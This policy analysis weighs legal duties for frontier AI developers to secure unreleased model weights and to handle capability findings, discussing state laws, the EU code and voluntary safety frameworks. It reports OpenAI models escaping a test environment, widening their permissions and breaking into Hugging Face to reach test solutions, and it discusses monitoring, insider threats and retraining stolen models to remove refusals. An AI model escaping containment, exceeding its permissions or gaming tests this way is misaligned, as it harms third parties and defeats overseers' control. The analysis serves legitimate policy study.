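# Legally Required Internal Procedures for AI Developers' Model Weights and Capability Findings

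## Model weights, capability findings and the rules for handling them

Before they release a new model, the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold two kinds of sensitive material. The first is the model itself, stored as a very large file of numbers known as its weights. The second is what their staff have learned about it, including test results, scores, and reports of things the model did that nobody asked for. For most of the industry's history, company policy alone governed both. Lawmakers in several American states have since begun to write parts of that policy into law. The open question is whether they should go further and require leading developers to write, follow, review and enforce internal procedures for who can access the weights of unreleased models and how results about those models are shared.

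### Model weights

A language model is a network of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer system runs huge quantities of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a model that somebody could run.

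Rebuilding such a model means paying again for computing power, data and research, whereas running a stolen copy is cheap. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of the network. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights.

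Most of a developer's safeguards do not apply to a private copy of the model. The company can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts only when people use the model through its online service. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person with a private copy can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The company may not notice the copying, because the original file stays where it was. It also cannot get the copy back, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

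Few outright thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The report covers letters from Representative Ro Khanna asking five American companies for data on attempts to access their weights. The low number of known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare, since a company whose weights are stolen may have no duty to tell anyone.

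Weight files reach terabytes in size, so moving one is slow and a monitoring system can detect the transfer. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the whole file, because they can send the model questions through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. For such reasons, RAND considered weights easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. Once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, securing particular copies achieves nothing.

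### Unreleased models and internal use

An unreleased model is a model, or a version of one, that its developer has not made available outside the company. For example, a company may sell access to a model that refuses dangerous requests while its researchers work with an unreleased "helpful-only" version, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe as designed to comply with any request. Most leading developers release a model by letting customers use it over the internet, without publishing the weights.

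Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without release. The strongest model a company has is often in this state for weeks or months, because staff need time to test it and fix what they find, and because it is already useful for writing code and running experiments. Delaney and colleagues give three examples:

- OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch.
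- GPT-5 had three weeks of outside safety testing, though the internal period may have been longer.
- Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Even then it went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

Delaney and colleagues expect some companies to hold a model back for longer if it speeds up AI research so much that selling it would help competitors.

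Definitions of internal deployment differ, and a drafter will have to choose one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the work a model does inside the company, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. The paper's reason is that a model sold to the public may also be generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, with permissions no customer would get. A duty that covers only unreleased models would miss such a model.

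After a model's public release, regulators can learn about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such signals, and that information comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it.

Insiders are people with authorised access to a developer's systems, including contractors. An insider may be a spy, a thief or a conscientious employee in a hurry. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on insiders because they doubt that outside hackers would find an unreleased model any easier to steal than a released one. Insiders, however, may already have access to the more capable unreleased model and to versions without safety filters.

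### Capability findings

A capability finding is a result from testing or use inside the company about what a model can do, including dangerous abilities and failed safeguards.

A dangerous-capability test asks whether a model would help someone do serious harm. In one trial that Delaney and colleagues cite, Anthropic gave people a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview for work on virology protocols and compared them with people who had an older model and people who had no AI help. The finding is the difference in how the groups performed. Most developers set capability thresholds in their safety policies and promise stronger security or safeguards once a model approaches or crosses one, so such a result can determine whether the company may release the model. An attacker who obtained the result and its methods could also learn which model is worth stealing and what to ask it.

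A benchmark score is sensitive before launch because of its timing. It records how a model did on a standard set of tasks, such as the software-engineering problems in SWE-Bench Pro, and the company will probably publish it within weeks. Until then, it can alert competitors to a training run they did not know about, and people can profit from early news about a model. *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, 2026), drawing on reporting by WIRED, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. An analytics firm had flagged 77 suspicious positions across 60 accounts tied to OpenAI events, and 13 new accounts had staked over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser. Those bets concerned launches and executives, and the published analysis does not show that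 insiders placed them all. Bettors could use a leaked score the same way in any market that takes bets on a launch date or on which company leads.

Reports of misbehaviour in internal use, by contrast, arise unplanned. An engineer notices that a model tried an action it had no permission for, or finds from a log that it acquired computing resources it did not need, and at first no one can tell whether the event is a bug or a warning sign. For that reason, Delaney and colleagues want the threshold for recording such events set low. The most serious example so far is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, traced to OpenAI models that had escaped an internal test.

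### Keeping in and passing on

A procedure for model weights mainly has to keep copies from reaching anyone unauthorized. Hardly anyone needs the whole file, so the procedure must limit who has access. A procedure for capability findings needs the same limit, to keep results from competitors, speculators and would-be attackers. It must also list who has to be told and by when. Otherwise a result may not reach the people who decide on release, the board or a regulator, and the model may be put to use without a warning that someone at the company already had.

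Weights and capability findings also differ in physical form. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares weights with the technical know-how behind AI progress. A company can confine weights to servers and keep them off laptops, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The study covers research techniques, so its comparison applies to findings only by analogy. The analogy works well for leaks, since a finding can be as short as "the new model passed the virology test". It does not extend to disclosure, because a company rarely has to tell outsiders about its techniques but may well have to tell them about a dangerous result.

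Events at OpenAI illustrate the difference between protecting model weights and protecting capability findings. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it had kept much of its research documentation on the shared platforms GitHub and Slack, according to NDTV's syndicated copy of the story, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI replied that its main code repository does not contain model weights and that it has restricted access to sensitive work. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. His lawyer stressed that prosecutors had charged him under a recording statute and not with stealing trade secrets, as Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reported. Whatever the facts turn out to be, a microphone can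 pick up a test result that executives discuss aloud but not terabytes of weights.

Earlier the same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). That may be right, but a procedure that only restricts sharing gives a worried researcher no authorised way to take a result outside the company. A good procedure would specify in advance which outside bodies may receive what information, who approves the disclosure, and where the researcher can turn if the approver refuses.

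Charnock and colleagues propose giving high-level summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators, or to trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. Delaney and colleagues would describe a company's defences against insiders in a separate confidential annex, because the description could help a malicious insider evade them. They add that a misbehaving AI system might gain access to the report, a risk that older secrecy rules never had to address.

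### Three arrangements and one copied checkpoint

Rules for weights and findings can rest on three different footings.

A **voluntary framework** is a safety policy that a developer adopts without being legally required to, and that it can change. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) identified twelve companies that had published one. Eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of model weights, and all twelve provided for future revisions.

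A **publish-and-follow law** requires the developer to write such a policy and follow it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", as quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law does not set how strong that protection must be, and Delaney and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a minimum standard for the plan. An analysis for the California State Assembly similarly described a mid-2025 version of the bill as a light-touch measure that relied on transparency and prescribed no particular standards.

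A **written-procedure duty** requires the developer to establish, maintain, follow and enforce written internal procedures on a named risk. In the form compared here, the law also sets a standard the procedures must meet, such as being reasonable for the danger involved. The developer writes the procedures, but a regulator, auditor or court can find them inadequate.

An invented case illustrates the difference. An engineer at a large developer has permission to run experiments on an unreleased model. On a Friday evening the approved machines are full, so she copies a checkpoint to a server that the company has not cleared for weights, planning to delete it on Monday. Two weeks earlier, the company's testers had recorded that this checkpoint was far better at breaking into computer networks than any model the company sold. A colleague finds the copy before she deletes it. No outsider has taken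 the file, and nobody has been harmed.

| What an outsider might want | Voluntary framework | Publish-and-follow law | Written-procedure duty with an adequacy standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| To read the rule | Whatever the company has published | The published framework, perhaps with redactions | The full internal procedure, for a regulator or auditor with power to inspect; the public may see none of it |
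| To learn of the copy | The company decides | Only if the event counts as reportable | Only if the law adds a reporting duty, or an inspector finds the record later |
| To hold the company to its rule | Criticism and lost business | A penalty, if the copying broke a promise in the framework | A penalty, if the company did not follow or enforce its procedure |
| To object that the rule was too weak | Persuasion | No ground for action, if the framework covers the topic | A ground for action in itself |

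Under the voluntary framework, an outsider who hears a rumour can write to the company, as Khanna did, but the company does not have to explain the copy. General laws against deceptive statements might still apply if it had told customers something untrue.

Under the publish-and-follow law, whether a company is in breach depends heavily on how it words its own framework. If the framework states that weights stay on approved servers, the engineer's shortcut is a breach. If it promises only access controls "appropriate to the risk", the company can reasonably argue that there was no breach. Precise promises therefore create more liability than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to draft vaguely.

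The state would probably not hear of the copy anyway. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 treats unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury, and here nobody was hurt. Injury is a late point at which to require a report, because nobody can recall the copies by the time a stolen model has injured someone.

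The written-procedure duty lets a regulator question the company's rule itself. The regulator could ask why one person was able to copy a whole checkpoint without a second approval, whether moving terabytes of data set off any alarm, and what the company did afterwards. The drawback is that somebody must decide what "adequate" means in a field where practice changes within months, and may do so in hindsight. The duty also does not reveal the copying by itself. It makes the company keep records, which help only if someone with authority reads them or an employee speaks up.

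Whoever investigates on Monday also needs to know the testers' finding that the model copied to the unapproved server could break into networks. If that finding never left the testing team, the security staff may log the copy as a minor lapse and close the ticket. Under SB 53, an outsider would have trouble discovering the mistake because, as Kwon and Casper observe, the state receives summaries of risk and not the underlying test data. If the law required written procedures for handling findings, a regulator could ask who received the result, when, and why the security team did not.

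## Whether to rely on voluntary commitments or impose a legal duty

The leading developers already publicly promise some of what a written-procedure duty would require. The case for a legal duty therefore depends on how much those promises cover and how reliably developers will keep them once doing so becomes expensive.

### What three developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to keeping its protections at or above a level it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). This level combines filters on what the model will answer with security controls against theft of the weights. The policy does not list the security controls, but a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes on its page of policy updates, gives more detail. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after giving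 a reason, confirming the request on a hardware device and obtaining approval. Anthropic would also plant fake weight files as traps for intruders. Under such rules, the engineer in the invented case probably could not have copied the checkpoint on her own. Anthropic called the plan non-binding but said that many of the measures were already in place.

Anthropic's promise is weakest on insiders. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must withstand. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. The standard still covers unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the filters would bring this about more readily than theft. It added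 that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. The current promise to match or exceed ASL-3 appears to keep this exclusion.

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months on its tests, their results and its reasoning about the remaining risk. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

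Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to the unredacted report. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a minimally redacted version, because it concluded that some facts are important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with all of them. A legal procedure for capability findings would also have to resolve this conflict between informing staff and protecting sensitive information.

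OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each category of dangerous capability it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the frameworks of eleven other companies. The comparison found that OpenAI describes in some detail the security it requires for models that reach the High threshold, including independent security audits, but not for those that reach the Critical one. OpenAI also does not state how much security would be enough.

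OpenAI's procedures for handling capability findings are more specific. Staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises company leaders. Those leaders can decide without the group, and the board can reverse their decision. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to alert anyone outside the company if a model reaches the Critical level. Even so, in August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A legal deadline could hardly have produced a faster disclosure, but the company could have chosen to say nothing.

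Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most explicit of the three about how strong weight security should be. It matches its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, which rank security on a five-step scale by how capable an attacker it can withstand. However, in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind describes stronger security only as "recommended". The company "aims" to inform government authorities when a model reaches a threshold and poses a material risk to public safety, and it does not commit to publishing test results.

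OpenAI and Anthropic keep their voluntary commitments separate from the documents they write to meet legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and said that its voluntary Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). The law may therefore not require a company to keep a promise that appears only in its voluntary documents.

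### How a promise changes

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. As Stelling and colleagues point out, that version also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without them.

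The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the demanding security measures became recommendations for the industry. For a model that could replace the world's scarce weapons specialists, or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers reach roughly SL4, the second-highest of RAND's security levels. In the weapons case, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. In the research case, it promises ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of AI development, which its AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

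The pledge to delay also became conditional. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

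Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post published with the new version. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not establish that they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and here Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest level, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

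These are serious reasons, and the rewrite also added obligations, including the Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them. But the new safety goals are public targets and, in Anthropic's words, not "hard commitments". Anthropic withdrew its central pledge through its own amendment procedure, and nobody outside the company had the power to object.

OpenAI has also revised its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the April 2025 revision as setting stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch thought the new version clearer than the old one but objected that it rarely said how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that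 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

A voluntary commitment can also weaken without a change in its wording. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had a clause that let it judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. If competitors weaken their safeguards, the clause permits weaker protection. For Google DeepMind, they found only a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates, and no indication of whether those bodies advise or decide.

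### What two grading studies could measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The third commitment covered unreleased and proprietary weights. The companies agreed to store them securely, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access "to those whose job function requires it". They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

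Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, and two researchers independently scored every indicator. The two agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

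Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on weight security. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%, because Palantir's score appears as zero in one place and 100% in another. Most companies scored zero either way. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators, but Anthropic missed the one for limiting access to the weights, and OpenAI missed the one for an insider-threat programme. Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored on passing findings to government, because both had agreements that gave a federal AI institute access to their models.

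A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have had excellent security and kept it private, which Wang and colleagues accept can be a sensible precaution. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish how they complied. Some of them barely develop models, so a weight-security commitment made little sense for them. The low scores therefore do not show that weights were poorly guarded, only that the public could not tell whether they were, a year or more after most companies had signed.

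The second study graded the promises themselves. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving vague wording such as "may consider" less credit than a firm commitment. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap between companies' scores and full marks comes from practices that at least one company had already adopted.

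| Criterion | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| Openness about test results | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit or review | 75% | 50% | 10% |

Scores for security measures varied more than those for any other kind of safeguard. Amazon received 74% for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI received 40%, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver 0%. No company scored above 25% for having outsiders verify that its security was sufficient.

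These scores also need careful interpretation. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and SaferAI had helped one of the graded companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version that the study graded. More importantly, Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework describes a process, and could not judge whether the process was good or whether the company followed it. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety document even though it had promised to share test results. That lapse came to light because the document should have been public, whereas outsiders would not see that an approval was missing from an access log.

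### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest evidence so far that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally. The models found an unknown flaw in software that supplied code packages to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. They gained wider permissions inside OpenAI's research systems and then found routes into Hugging Face's, where they opened a database of solutions to the test.

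OpenAI later ran its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the incident and concluded that the new system could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The company made this estimate itself, knowing what to look for. In September another model got onto the live internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. This time monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

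The breach did not depend on a customer using a model, so rules that begin at release would have come too late. It is less direct evidence for the duty considered here. The models broke out by themselves, and the account describes no theft of weights, so rules about which employees may copy a checkpoint would not have stopped them. A procedure for capability findings might have helped if it had required the people who design test environments to learn how well the models could hack.

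### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

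Keeping these promises would mean a real change for some signatories. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had all scored zero for internal audit in the study by Stelling and colleagues. The auditor also addresses a defect that Wang and colleagues criticized in the 2023 commitments, which provided no way to monitor whether companies kept them. How much the auditor helps depends on what it may inspect and whom it may tell. If it reports only to the company, the public will know no more than before. And if a company dismisses its auditor or dissolves its committee, the government can complain but cannot impose a penalty.

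### The argument for a duty

Some support for binding rules comes from within the industry. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant developers, deciding which ones must justify the safety of their systems and whether the justifications are adequate. That comes close to a duty with an adequacy standard, although Anthropic does not propose this duty. The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. The argument for a legal duty has four premises, each open to challenge.

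Much of the harm from a lapse would fall on people outside the company. Hugging Face did not build the models that broke into its systems, and the victims of a stolen model would have had no say in how its developer stored it. The developer would suffer too, because its weights are among its most valuable property, and this gives it a strong reason to keep competitors out. But it has less reason to spend heavily on stopping a thief who wants the model for a single attack and would never compete with it.

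Companies have less incentive to report findings of dangerous capabilities than to guard their weights. Hiding a dangerous test result from competitors serves a company's own interests, but promptly telling a regulator about it may prevent a launch. Weak incentives are therefore a stronger reason to require companies to report findings than to require them to guard weights.

Competition rewards companies that put precautions off. Anthropic defends its own rewrite by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But in 2026 companies did hold back without a law. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic also credits its 2023 policy with encouraging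 OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months.

OpenAI tightened its rules after its models broke into another company's systems, and a competitor without such an incident may see no reason to follow. Competitive pressure also depends on how much a precaution costs. Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, so competition is a poor excuse for lacking basic controls such as a second approval before anyone copies weights. The pressure is much greater at SL4 and above, where a rule that bound every competitor would help most. But a state law or one of the pending federal bills would still not cover some foreign developers.

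The best-supported premise is that outsiders cannot check how careful a company is. Both grading studies ran into this limit, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with a thin document from a careless one with a detailed document. One objection to a legal duty is that companies can hire auditors voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, commissions an outside review about once a year and bars reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company.

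Those arrangements are useful but narrow. The annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. In the second case, the company itself decides whether the model qualifies. A legal duty would not solve the problem either unless an inspector or an embedded assessor could read the records.

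Finally, a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. The February 2026 rewrite is the main example, but Stelling and colleagues describe others. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that companies need the freedom to revise their commitments in order to improve them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, and few legislatures could have moved as fast. This is a good argument against putting detailed security rules in a statute, but it is weaker against a duty that sets a minimum and lets companies exceed it. Under such a law, OpenAI could have made the same improvements but would have needed permission to go below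 the minimum.

### Objections to a duty

A mandate might produce paperwork without security, because a company can ignore an impressive procedure or faithfully follow a poor one. A fixed requirement can also cause problems for a company that complies sincerely. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. The company later found that this schedule pushed its teams to run tests often when they should have been improving them. It also acknowledged that one round finished three days late. It extended the interval to six months. If a statute had set the three-month interval, Anthropic would have had to keep running hurried tests until the legislature changed the law.

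The example is a stronger argument against writing fixed intervals into law than against requiring written procedures. Anthropic noticed the problem because it compared its conduct with a written rule. A duty to follow and enforce the procedure would also let a regulator ask for access logs and records of decisions instead of accepting a well-written document. Some companies would still do the minimum. Evidence on how often that happens comes from industries with a longer history of mandated procedures, and it is mainly relevant to what form the duty should take.

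A related worry is that rules would freeze practice in a field that changes every few months. Anthropic says it has found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Drafters can address this by requiring a result, or an adequate plan, and leaving the methods to the company. But a flexible statute would also let companies copy vague language from their current frameworks into their legal documents. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded relied on phrases like "as appropriate" for major decisions. The law's effectiveness would then depend on the expertise of whoever judged adequacy.

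Cost is harder to judge, because companies publish little about what they spend on security. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, a heavy burden for a company that spends billions on computing. But monitoring thousands of AI agents is a different task from approving access to a weight file, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of written procedures. Those would mostly take up staff time and slow down research, which a large developer should be able to manage. Anthropic favours outside oversight but asks that it not burden smaller developers unnecessarily, and a threshold based on size would largely prevent that.

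The most important objection for a drafter to consider is that the duty could create a new target. A full procedure for protecting weights describes where the weights are, who can reach them and which alarms guard them. If every large developer had to send that document to one government office, a single intrusion could expose them all. A collection of unpublished test results would be almost as attractive to a thief. Wang and colleagues, who want more disclosure, concede that complete openness about weight security could undermine it. Anthropic restricts its unredacted Risk Reports, which shows that a company can have similar fears about its own staff.

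The danger comes from gathering the documents in one place, and a duty to write and follow procedures does not require that. The law can leave the full text with the developer, let an authorised inspector read it on the premises, and require the company to send the state only a summary and a notice of each revision. Inspectors will then find it harder to compare companies or to notice that several share the same weakness. For the most sensitive details of weight security, that drawback is probably worth accepting. The same arrangement would not suit capability findings, because some of them have to reach the state.

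## What enacted laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted rules that affect model weights and capability findings. The three state laws require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but don't set a level of protection. The European rule requires adequate protection but leaves developers considerable freedom over the details.

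Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier article with wording close to California's, so commentary from 2025 may describe provisions that no longer exist.

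Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty to have a frontier AI framework starts a year later, on 1 January 2028, under the enacted version, Public Act 104-0538. Release reports and summaries about internal use have no such delay, so they appear to be due from January 2027.

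According to Kwon and Casper, the European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice, published three weeks earlier, sets out measures that companies signing it can use to meet them.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework duty starts 1 January 2028 | In force |
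| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations by default |
| Annual revenue for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test in the default rule |
| Weight security | Describe the "approach", implement it and follow it | Describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it, implement it and follow it | As in California | Ensure adequate protection |
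| Insiders | Named, as "internal" parties | Named | Named | Covered so far as adequate protection requires |
| Findings about released models | Published summary | Published summary | Published summary in machine-readable form | Detailed report to the regulator |
| Findings about internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential summary to the state emergency management agency | Mainly a high-level framework, on Kwon and Casper's reading |

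### Which developers the laws cover

The three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and any later retraining. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past this threshold, so the laws can apply before a finished model exists.

The duty to protect weights applies only to a large frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue, combined with that of companies under common ownership, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could train a model as capable as any competitor's without having to describe how it protects the weights. It would only have to publish a short report at release, with details such as the model's languages and intended uses.

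Three business groups objected to the revenue test while SB 53 was before the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records their argument that small companies, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can also build dangerous models. The expert group whose report inspired the bill had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. The objection is strong for weight security, because the harm a stolen model can do does not depend on its maker's revenue. The case for the threshold is that small companies can less easily afford compliance, and that legislators can extend the duty later.

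Compute is also an imperfect measure. The committee expected training to become more efficient, so a model capable of catastrophic harm might need less compute. Under the bill it analysed, California's Department of Technology would recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature could adopt them.

New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research. The European default threshold of 10²⁵ operations is one-tenth of the American one, but the European regulator can also consider other evidence, such as how many businesses use a model.

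### What the state laws require for weights

A framework in any of the three states must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by internal or external parties. The wording is the same in all three laws.

The California law's reference to internal parties covers employees and contractors, but a framework can address insiders and still offer little protection against them. The law's wording does not appear to forbid a company from excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it guards against, as Anthropic's voluntary policy does, as long as its framework says so truthfully.

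The word "transfer" in the clause may not cover every kind of unauthorized access. Copying a checkpoint to another server is a transfer, but opening the weights where they are stored, or running the model there without permission, is not obviously one. The same statute uses the broader phrase "unauthorized access" when it defines a critical safety incident, so the legislature had suitable wording available. A framework could describe its controls on copying without saying who may open the files.

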